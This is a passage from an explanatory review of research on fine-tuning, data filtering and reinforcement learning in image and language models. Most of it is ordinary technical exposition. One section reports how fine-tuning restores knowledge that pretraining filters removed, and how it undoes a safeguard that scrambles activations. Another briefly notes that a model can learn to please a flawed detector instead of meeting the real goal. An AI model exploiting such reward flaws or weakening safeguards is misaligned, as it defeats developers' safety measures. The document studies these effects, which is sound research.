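The standard deviation of the attribute falls from 20 to about 2.2, but the object's centre moves from 0 to 2, a fifth of the way to the dog. The error falls from 19 to about 2.3 in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. The dog prompt makes the "furry" attribute reliable, while the frog prompt still mostly determines the animal.

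This explanation assumes that the generator already represents furry frogs in the right place, with uncertainty only about the attribute. The experiment supports that assumption for many combinations. Because the method doesn't change the weights, the base model could already produce any picture the method elicits, as with the unseen combinations that small models drew after overprompting. Fine-tuning on a few furry frogs could therefore bring the same improvement only by eliciting an ability the model already has.

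The method still depends on what the base model has learned, since a common substitute can't supply the appearance of an animal that was absent from pretraining. It also doesn't fix every rare combination. When Malakouti and Kovashka applied it to their reversed scenes, the bias fell from 23.1 to 15.7 points, but the score for the requested caption also fell, from 56.6 to 43.4. This is probably because the early steps set a picture's layout, so a misleading common scene at that stage can cause lasting errors.

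### Rewards for correct pictures

Fine-tuning on examples requires correct pictures, which are hard to find for rare combinations. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on its own pictures and rewarded the correct ones. It used GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks the number, colour and position of objects.

For each prompt, the model generates a group of pictures. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with three gets a reward of 0.75 and a picture with four gets 1. Each picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

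A flow-matching model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the picture, so nothing varies along the way. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same. They also used 10 steps per picture in training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster.

The table shows how often the detector judged a picture correct. For the tests on unseen objects and counts, the researchers left those objects and counts out of the fine-tuning prompts.

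| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, all prompts | 63% | 95% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Colours on the right objects | 52% | 86% |
| 20 unseen kinds of object, all prompts | 64% | 90% |
| 20 unseen kinds of object, position | 26% | 84% |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |

Counting and positioning also improved for objects that were not in the fine-tuning prompts, so the model did not just memorise arrangements of the objects in those prompts. Pretraining probably included the unseen objects, though, so the test shows that these skills carry over to other familiar objects. Higher counts were harder, and the model still failed about half the time. On a separate benchmark with different objects and wording, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, but the one for textures fell slightly.

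These results contrast with the experiment in which fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned images made counting worse. One plausible reason is that the reward depends directly on the number of objects, while an ordinary loss hardly changes when one object is missing. The two experiments also used different models and amounts of training.

Training with rewards can also damage a model, though less drastically than the overwriting in the shapes experiment. Training without a penalty for moving away from the base model reached the same GenEval score as training with one, but an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01.

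### Later tests of the gains

Other models have shown similar gains. *TDM-R1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the GenEval score of a fast generator, which needs only four steps per picture, from 61 to 92 percent. But GenEval's detector has become less dependable as generators have improved. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the original GenEval program had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. Those pictures came from another system, but the result suggests that a low score can partly reflect the program's mistakes. Training on the detector's output may then teach a model to draw pictures that the detector recognises.

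*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found signs that part of Flow-GRPO's apparent improvement comes from the scoring. The study compared the public Flow-GRPO model with its base model on 398 new prompts, using both people and automatic judges. A detector similar to GenEval's accepted 90 percent of the Flow-GRPO pictures that people called correct, but only 79 percent of the correct base-model pictures, which a second program had picked out of 16 tries per prompt.

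Much of the improvement is real, however. On 140 prompts with objects that the original reward program could not recognise, the success rate on a single try rose from 67 to 93 percent. A picture counted as a success only if two automatic judges both accepted it.

To find out how much the base model could already do, Bhatnagar had people look through several of its pictures for a correct one. On the 319 prompts that didn't mention position, which covered counts, colours and combinations of objects, they found one among the first three pictures 76 percent of the time. A single picture from the model fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO was correct equally often. On these prompts, fine-tuning mostly taught the model to do in one try what it could already do in three.

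The results were different for the 79 prompts that mentioned position. On these, people found a correct picture among eight from the base model only 52 percent of the time, while a single Flow-GRPO picture was correct 92 percent of the time. The base model seems to have repeated the same wrong layouts instead of placing objects at random. If each picture had an independent one in four chance of being correct, roughly the base model's GenEval score for position, eight pictures would include a correct one 90 percent of the time. But many of the new prompts were harder than GenEval's, so this comparison is rough.

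Bhatnagar also counted the prompts that only one of the models solved within 128 tries. Flow-GRPO alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3, or 5 under a revised rule for doubtful cases. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Most of the other 10 combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

The reweighting formula for rewards predicts that the odds of success rise by the same factor on every prompt if β and the reward advantage are the same for all prompts. The average factor was about six, but it varied between prompts far more than chance would explain. Applying one factor to every prompt would have raised success to 61.5 percent, while Flow-GRPO reached 68 percent. Learning that carries over between prompts, which the formula leaves out, could explain some of this. The model may have learned "left of" from simple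 prompts, where the base model sometimes succeeded and earned rewards, and then applied it to coloured objects, which the base model almost never placed correctly. By Li and Liu's test, success on the ten prompts that the base model failed in all 1,024 tries counts as a new capability at that budget, even though training could only reward images the model itself generated.

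## Fine-tuning language models on facts and subjects missing from pretraining

A language model can learn to repeat a new fact and still be unable to use it. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on two invented facts, that Ada Kurz was born in Ostrel and that Ostrel is in the region of Mavia. The model may repeat both facts but answer wrongly when a user asks which region Kurz comes from. Competence in a whole subject requires even more. A model that can recite a thousand medical facts may be unable to help with a patient whose symptoms don't appear in any of them.

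### New facts and false answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the simplest case, in which a model only has to repeat facts. They first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, could already produce. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and, for each set, recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question.

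| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | the most probable answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | the most probable answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | only sampled answers are ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer is right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts. The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. This is partly a result of how they sorted the facts, since the model could already answer many of the known questions when training began. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it answered every training question correctly, so fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat new facts.

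As the model fitted the unknown facts, it gave more false answers about other things. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect in a linear formula,

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same for unknown facts. If half of the dataset is unknown, fitting all of that half should cost about 4 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at its peak to 38.8 percent after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the fine-tuning data didn't contain.

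The damage is clearest in models fine-tuned on a single category. The table shows their accuracy in percent on all test facts and on the facts the base model had answered reliably.

| Fine-tuned only on | All facts, at peak | All facts, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, at peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
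| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Fine-tuning worked best on facts that the model got right only some of the time. Training on these facts taught the model nothing about the test facts, so the improvement must come from elicitation, meaning better recall of what it already knew.

In another run, Gekhman and colleagues kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was then 61.8 percent both at the peak and after 50 passes, so long training on unfamiliar questions is not harmful in itself. The harm seems to come from training the model to give answers it has no basis for. However, the retrained model declined more than 40 percent of the test questions, including some it would have got right. At the peak, it answered about 36 percent of all questions correctly and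 22 percent incorrectly, compared with 43 and 57 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism from other research. After a model learns new facts, the words in their answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If so, the model may still contain the old facts, but the new answers interfere with recalling them. Gekhman and colleagues studied only one language model and didn't test this by briefly retraining it, as Jain and colleagues did with their letter-counting models.

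### Facts stored in a form that questions can't reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, found that a model can recite a text without being able to answer questions about it. They pretrained language models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and then asked the same questions about the other half. Models pretrained on only one version of each biography answered fewer than one in ten of these questions correctly, while models pretrained on several rewordings of each biography, with the sentences in varying order, answered more than nine in ten.

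Linear readouts of the models' internal activity suggest why. In models trained on varied wordings, facts such as a person's birthplace could be read from the activity at the person's name. In models trained on one wording, the birthplace became readable only near the point where it appears in the biography. If "Ostrel" always follows the same sentences about Ada Kurz, a model can predict it from those sentences without linking it to her name. It may then fail to answer a question that gives her name without those sentences.

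Fine-tuning on questions did not fix this, although the facts were in the model. A failure after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. When pretraining included reworded biographies of some people, the models could also answer questions about others whose biographies appeared in only one version. They had apparently learned to store a person's facts under that person's name.

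*Part 3.2* of the same series tested what models can do with facts they retrieve easily. The models did badly at simple classifications and comparisons, such as judging whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, unless they wrote the fact down first. Given facts about a person, they almost never produced the person's name. These models had learned the facts in pretraining, so trouble using facts isn't unique to fine-tuning.

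### Memorised facts that fail in two-step questions

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) called this problem the "Knowing–Using Gap" and looked for its cause inside the network. They took facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before fine-tuning, six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights could answer at most 6 percent of sampled questions about these facts.

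The models were trained on single facts and then tested on questions that combine two. For example, they learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. In a chaining question, they had to name the drug that targets genes expressed in the embryo. In an intersection question, they had to name something that two facts share, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. The models answered at least 77 percent of intersection questions correctly, but this is weak evidence of reasoning, because they had already memorised the right answer for each drug separately.

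The models were much worse at chaining. After fine-tuning with LoRA on 1,000 facts, they repeated at least 97 percent of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of chaining questions. Accuracy on the biomedical questions stayed between 8 and 18 percent when the number of facts varied from 100 to 10,000 and when models of different sizes were used.

Dai and colleagues also ran separate fine-tunings, each on just the facts behind a single question. The success rate rose to about 30 percent with LoRA and to between 30 and 61 percent when they trained all the weights. In successful runs, the model typically answered the chaining question correctly several passes after it had memorised the facts. These rates probably overstate the models' reasoning, because each model had just memorised two answers, one of which was the answer to the chaining question.

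#### Moving activations between layers

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, the activation, for every token. Dai and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning stores a new fact in layers where the rest of the computation can't use it. They tested this with a method they call self-patching:

1. Give the fine-tuned model a chaining question and record the activation of the starting term, here "embryo", after every layer.
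2. Run the question again, but replace the term's activation at one layer with the one recorded at another.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The procedure adds no outside information because the model computed every activation from the same question. The table gives the results in percent. "Best case" counts a question as answered if any pair of layers produced the right answer.

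| Model | Biomedical facts repeated | Biomedical chaining | Best case | Academic chaining | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 | 5.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 6.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 6.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

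Activations helped most when they were taken from early or late layers and moved into the middle ones, plausibly because the middle layers carry out the second step. If the link from "embryo" to IGFBP3 becomes available only in a late layer, the model can no longer look up a drug for IGFBP3.

The best-case figures need some caution because Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 pairs of layers and a chance to hit the right answer with each one. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted activations from unrelated questions, which raised chaining accuracy on the three Qwen models to only 15 to 19 percent. But this control moved activations only between matching layers, so it had far fewer chances. A more convincing check used about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but failed the chaining question. Moving the activation of the starting term recovered 64 percent of the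 answers, compared with 14 percent for a random token.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning also raised chaining accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, from 12 to 39 percent. This is not far below the best case of 50 percent, and the method doesn't require knowing which layers to use. The result fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can use a stored fact better once they have written it down.

Dai and colleagues repeated the test throughout fine-tuning. Before the model memorised the facts, moving activations rarely helped. Around the time it memorised them, moving activations between some pairs of layers began to produce the right answer. In successful runs, more and more pairs worked until the model could answer without intervention, while in failed runs the number of working pairs stopped growing before that point. Dai and colleagues explain that once a model repeats its training facts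 correctly, the loss is close to zero and hardly changes the weights.

#### A training remedy

Their remedy gives the network a reason to keep changing. While the model trains on single facts, an extra term in the loss pulls the starting term's activation in a middle layer towards its activation in a later one:

loss = error on the answer + λ × |h_middle − h_late|² / |h_late|².

Here h_middle and h_late are the two activations, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. Training treats h_late as fixed, so only the middle activation changes. The middle layer is halfway through the network, and the late layer is three quarters of the way through. The training data contain no two-step questions.

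With λ at 1, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7 percent on Qwen2.5-3B. On the two smaller Llama models, it rose from 8.9 to 10.6 percent and from 13.2 to 15.7 percent. The remedy beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons between runs with the same random seed, and the models still repeated about 98 percent of the facts. Applying the extra term to the tokens just before the starting term brought no gain, which supports the explanation. The models still failed more than four in five chaining questions, so either the location of the fact accounts for only part of the problem or the remedy only partly corrects it.

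### The same material in the prompt

A model can also take in new facts from its prompt, with no change to its weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares this with fine-tuning on the same material, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The datasets consist of invented facts, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

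One dataset describes fictional celebrities. In training, some names always came before their descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name from four options. With the dataset in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Its wrong answers were always names it had learned to produce during training. Like the image model that drew triangles for every small object, it followed a rule that fitted the training data.

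Lampinen and colleagues also invented a set of 110 categories with made-up names. For example, the training texts contain the facts that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and the model is tested on whether gruds are rony. Putting the texts in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, especially for deductions like this one and for reversed statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because other facts in the texts support the same conclusion. Both methods did badly on categories with only one fact in the texts.

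In these experiments, Gemini could reverse a statement or combine two statements when the text was in its prompt, but fine-tuning on the text did not enable it to draw the same inferences from facts stored in its weights.

The proposed remedy uses the first ability to make up for the lack of the second. Before fine-tuning, a language model rewords and reverses each training sentence. It also reads the whole dataset in its prompt and writes down what follows from each document combined with the others. The developer then fine-tunes on the original texts and these additions. In many of the tests, the fine-tuned model did better than a model given the original texts in its prompt.

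The remedy resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's varied biographies, but here a language model produces the variations. Strictly, it doesn't make fine-tuning generalise better, because if the added data include the reversed statement, the model is no longer being tested on anything new. This may not matter to a developer if someone can foresee what kinds of inference users will need. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and a training set can't contain them all.

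### Keeping a subject out of pretraining

Some developers want to keep certain knowledge out of a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. In 2023 Okawa and colleagues inferred from their threshold for coloured shapes that developers might prevent a harmful capability by keeping the concept rare enough in the training data, without removing every example. That inference applies to a model before any fine-tuning. Anyone who can download the weights can fine-tune them, so it also matters how much fine-tuning it takes to fill the gap.

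In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove documents about biology that could be misused. They tested the models with questions on related but harmless knowledge. The stricter filter removed about 8 percent of pretraining documents, many of them probably innocuous. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general abilities showed no loss.

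The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, the most that the researchers tried. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also didn't teach the filtered models the subject, but it quickly undid a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. Such text can't supply the missing facts, so the scrambled model must still have contained them. That safeguard behaved like the wrappers of Jain and colleagues, whereas the filtered models would have had to learn the facts.

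The filtered models did well, however, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but could read and apply them when given the text, just as Gemini could reason about gruds and abmes. Adding the scrambling safeguard to a filtered model made it much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, rarity in the training data can prevent a capability only when the model can't learn it from the rest of the data.

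#### Larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. After their strongest method, which replaced individual medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

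The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, but larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to close it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that filtering affected larger models more, but that its effects did not last after fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026) reports that training a model against medical text during pretraining, in addition to filtering, makes medical knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning.

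### What the rest of the data teaches

None of these filtering studies isolates the effect of leaving a few examples in place. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, isolated this effect using harmless skills. In chess, a player whose king is under attack, or in check, must respond to the threat. They trained models to predict the next move in recorded games, but let them learn from only a fraction f of the replies to check. The models could still read the other replies as part of the game.

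They found no threshold. Compared with a fully trained model that predicts the rest of the game equally well, the odds that a model prefers a legal reply to one that leaves the king in danger are multiplied by

(f + τ) / (1 + τ),

where τ measures how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill. It fell from about 0.15 early in training to 0.014 later. The table applies the formula to a position in which the fully trained model would prefer a legal reply with odds of 99 to 1.

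| Replies the model learns from | Probability of a legal reply, τ = 0.15 | Probability of a legal reply, τ = 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 58% |
| 3% | 94% | 81% |
| 10% | 96% | 92% |
| All | 99% | 99% |

Late in training, the first 3 percent of the replies makes the largest difference. The 2023 inference would suggest the opposite, that a small remainder should have little effect. The same formula predicted how well a model with 7 billion weights learned the capitals of countries, but it fitted several other skills poorly without adjustment.

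The result also contrasts with the sharp threshold that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies, which nothing else in the data helps to predict. In chess, a model can learn how pieces move and which squares they attack from positions without a check. Even models trained only on games without checks had learned part of the skill of replying to one. At the first check of a new game, they ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models.

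#### Bringing a missing skill back

Marosi and Antal then trained the models on the withheld data. The chess models, which had never learned from a reply to check, learned to reply with less than 1 percent of the data that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting a warm-up phase without such replies. To test whether the models had already half-learned the skill or just learned quickly, the researchers also taught them an arbitrary rule, made by shuffling the labels of the moves. A new model learned the real and arbitrary rules equally quickly, but the chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the arbitrary rule as for the real one. Much of their advantage was therefore specific to chess.

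The experiment with capitals gave a similar result. Starting from the last checkpoint, the 7-billion-weight models learned the capitals with 1 to 2 percent of the data they needed when trained from scratch. One of these models needed 12 times as much data to learn shuffled capitals, such as Rome for Norway, as to learn the real ones. A fact that fits what a model has already absorbed is evidently much easier to learn than an arbitrary one. Gekhman and colleagues' unknown facts may have included both kinds, since a model can have absorbed much that points to an answer without knowing the answer itself.

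Leaving a few examples of a skill in the training data also makes the skill easier to restore. Chess models that had learned from 3 percent of the replies to check later needed a quarter as much training to regain the skill as those that had learned from none. Keeping a concept rare may therefore hide a capability from tests while leaving it easier to restore than if every example had been removed. Removing every example is still more durable than training the skill away afterward, since chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it through further training.

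Learning a whole subject took longer. Marosi and Antal removed 97 percent of the text about the programming language Rust from a dataset, then trained a model with 7 billion weights on the rest. The model predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. When they resumed training on the complete data, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

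Writing working programs is a better test of competence than predicting terms. When the Rust text returned to the training data, 18 percent of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 45 percent of the unfiltered model's. After further training equal to 13 percent of the original run, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 37 and 41 percent. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted fine-tuning equal to only about 0.055 percent of their pretraining, so their resistance doesn't conflict with the filtered model's recovery of Rust.

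Starting test scores barely predicted how easily a model would regain a missing skill. Marosi and Antal took 207 runs in which the model began with about the same score as one that had never trained on the skill. They compared these runs in pairs to predict which model would need less data. Predictions based on the starting score were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions were right 85 percent of the time when they were based on the performance of a model of the same size and general progress that had trained on the skill all along.

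## Reinforcement learning and abilities the base model lacks

Marosi and Antal restored missing skills by training models on the withheld examples. Reinforcement learning instead gives a model only scores for its own attempts, often from a program that checks maths answers or tests code. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way can learn to do something the base model couldn't do at all.

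### A success has to come first

Fine-tuning on examples can change a model that has never produced anything like them, but reinforcement learning has no effect until one of the model's own outputs earns a reward. GRPO, a common method that Flow-GRPO adapted for images, compares the rewards for a group of attempts at each problem. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that learning then stalls. With eight attempts per problem, about 8 percent of groups contain a success if each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, but only about one group in 1,250 does if the chance is 0.01 percent.

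*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured the effect on a task in which a model must apply four operations in a row, such as rotations and letter shifts, to a string. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 percent even after 80 million tokens of training. A supervised warm-up on combined operations brought accuracy to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent with half as many tokens.

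### Base models catch up when they get more tries

To find out what a base model can do at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 1 percent chance per try, 256 tries include a success about 92 percent of the time.

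*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. In another run, the single-try success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while pass@256 fell.

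For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1 percent of tries, while the trained model solves the first in 90 percent of tries and never solves the second. Training has raised the average success rate on a single try from 1 to 45 percent. But the base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at 69 tries, and at 256 tries it is 92 percent, compared with 50 percent for the trained model.

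Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the base models' existing solutions more likely and added no new ones. On the hard competition problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

The reweighting formula for rewards explains the gain on a single try but not the loss at large k. Under the formula, a reward for right answers can only raise their probability, so pass@k could never fall. The loss probably occurs because strengthening an approach that works on many problems can suppress another approach that a few problems need. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses occur mainly on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2 to 10 percent of tries.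 Such losses would be a form of overwriting. Yue and colleagues found that pass@128 was much lower with a small penalty for moving away from the base model than without one, although such a penalty might be expected to limit the losses.

### Lucky guesses and answer format

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more tries. In an example from *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a base model had a perfect pass@k after 8,192 tries on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Random guessing among those 30 answers would have a 99 percent chance of hitting the right one within 128 tries.

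Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5 percent of tries. On school-level maths, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the main result, though the researchers checked only a few problems by hand.

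Some of the improvement in single-try accuracy comes from better answer formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly taught models to format their answers reliably. The paper examined 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model solved after training. The untrained model got them all wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but with random sampling it succeeded on 23.5 percent of single tries and solved all 29 within 64 tries. Longer training also produced a modest improvement in reasoning.

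### Longer training and stronger teachers

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would give the trained models a lasting advantage over their base models. NVIDIA reports that longer training did expand what models could solve in its 2025 ProRL project, but that progress eventually stalled. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, describe the ProRL result as evidence that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed even when sampled extensively. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that one reason for the disagreement is that Yue and colleagues tested standard maths and programming, which pretraining covers well, whereas the gains in ProRL included synthetic puzzles that pretraining hardly covers.

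Fine-tuning on examples from a stronger model can add abilities more directly. Yue and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on solutions generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, performed much better than its base model even when both were given many attempts at each problem (large k).

Such examples can also work by elicitation. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on only 29 reasoning traces (written-out solutions) from DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-weight model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out traces improved. LoRA with 0.03 percent as many trainable weights also produced substantial gains in the largest model, so that model's advantage did not come just from having more weights to train.

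Twenty-nine solutions contain very little mathematics, so the large model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. The smaller models may have lacked that knowledge, or they may have copied the style of long solutions without being able to carry out the steps reliably. The experiment also can't show that the large model's ability came from pretraining, because the Instruct models had already been fine-tuned.

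### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, chose a task where they could control which skills the model had practised. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes adjacent duplicate letters and another reverses the string. Applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

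They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, on about 116,000 worked solutions for single functions, until it could apply a function from its name alone. They then used reinforcement learning on single functions or on pairs, rewarding only the final answer. For comparison, they used rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own correct solutions. The table gives accuracy on combinations of functions that did not appear in this second stage.

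| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1 to 15 percent. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Lucky guesses are unlikely because the answer is a whole string. Before this training, the model mostly ignored part of the combination or misread its order. Afterwards, its most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

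The improvement carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through fine-tuning solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions, without any further Countdown training, it solved 35 percent. A model given the same reinforcement learning but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. Reinforcement learning evidently helped the model combine basic skills but did not teach it those skills.

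It is less certain that combining functions was new to the model. Llama's pretraining data surely included code with nested function calls, and Abdulsalam and colleagues object that reinforcement learning may have amplified a pattern the model learned from that code.

### When rewards fail to produce combinations

*OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate maths skills. The models often reached more than 69 percent accuracy on each skill but rarely solved problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave no reward for combining skills, and their own runs on single functions failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but the reverse may not hold.

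But rewarding combinations isn't always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) rewarded models for solving chains of three to five algebra problems. The models improved only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, even though they could already solve the individual problems.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports the same result for programs that transform coloured grids. After the models had learned single operations from examples, reinforcement learning produced no combinations. After fine-tuning on 250 programs that combined two operations, the model solved 34 percent of new two-operation tasks within 64 tries. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on combinations added 2.1 percentage points at 64 tries and nothing at 256 or more. It also didn't help with programs of three or four operations.

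The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Flipping a grid horizontally and vertically is the same as rotating it half a turn, so a model can learn this "combination" as a single operation. With examples that allowed such shortcuts, a model with 8 billion weights solved 0.6 percent of the test tasks, compared with 18.3 percent when the examples required two operations. The confounded shapes had the same weakness, because a simpler rule also fitted the data.

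These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues if reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve some pairs of functions, whereas Ma and Anand's model almost never combined two operations after training on single operations.

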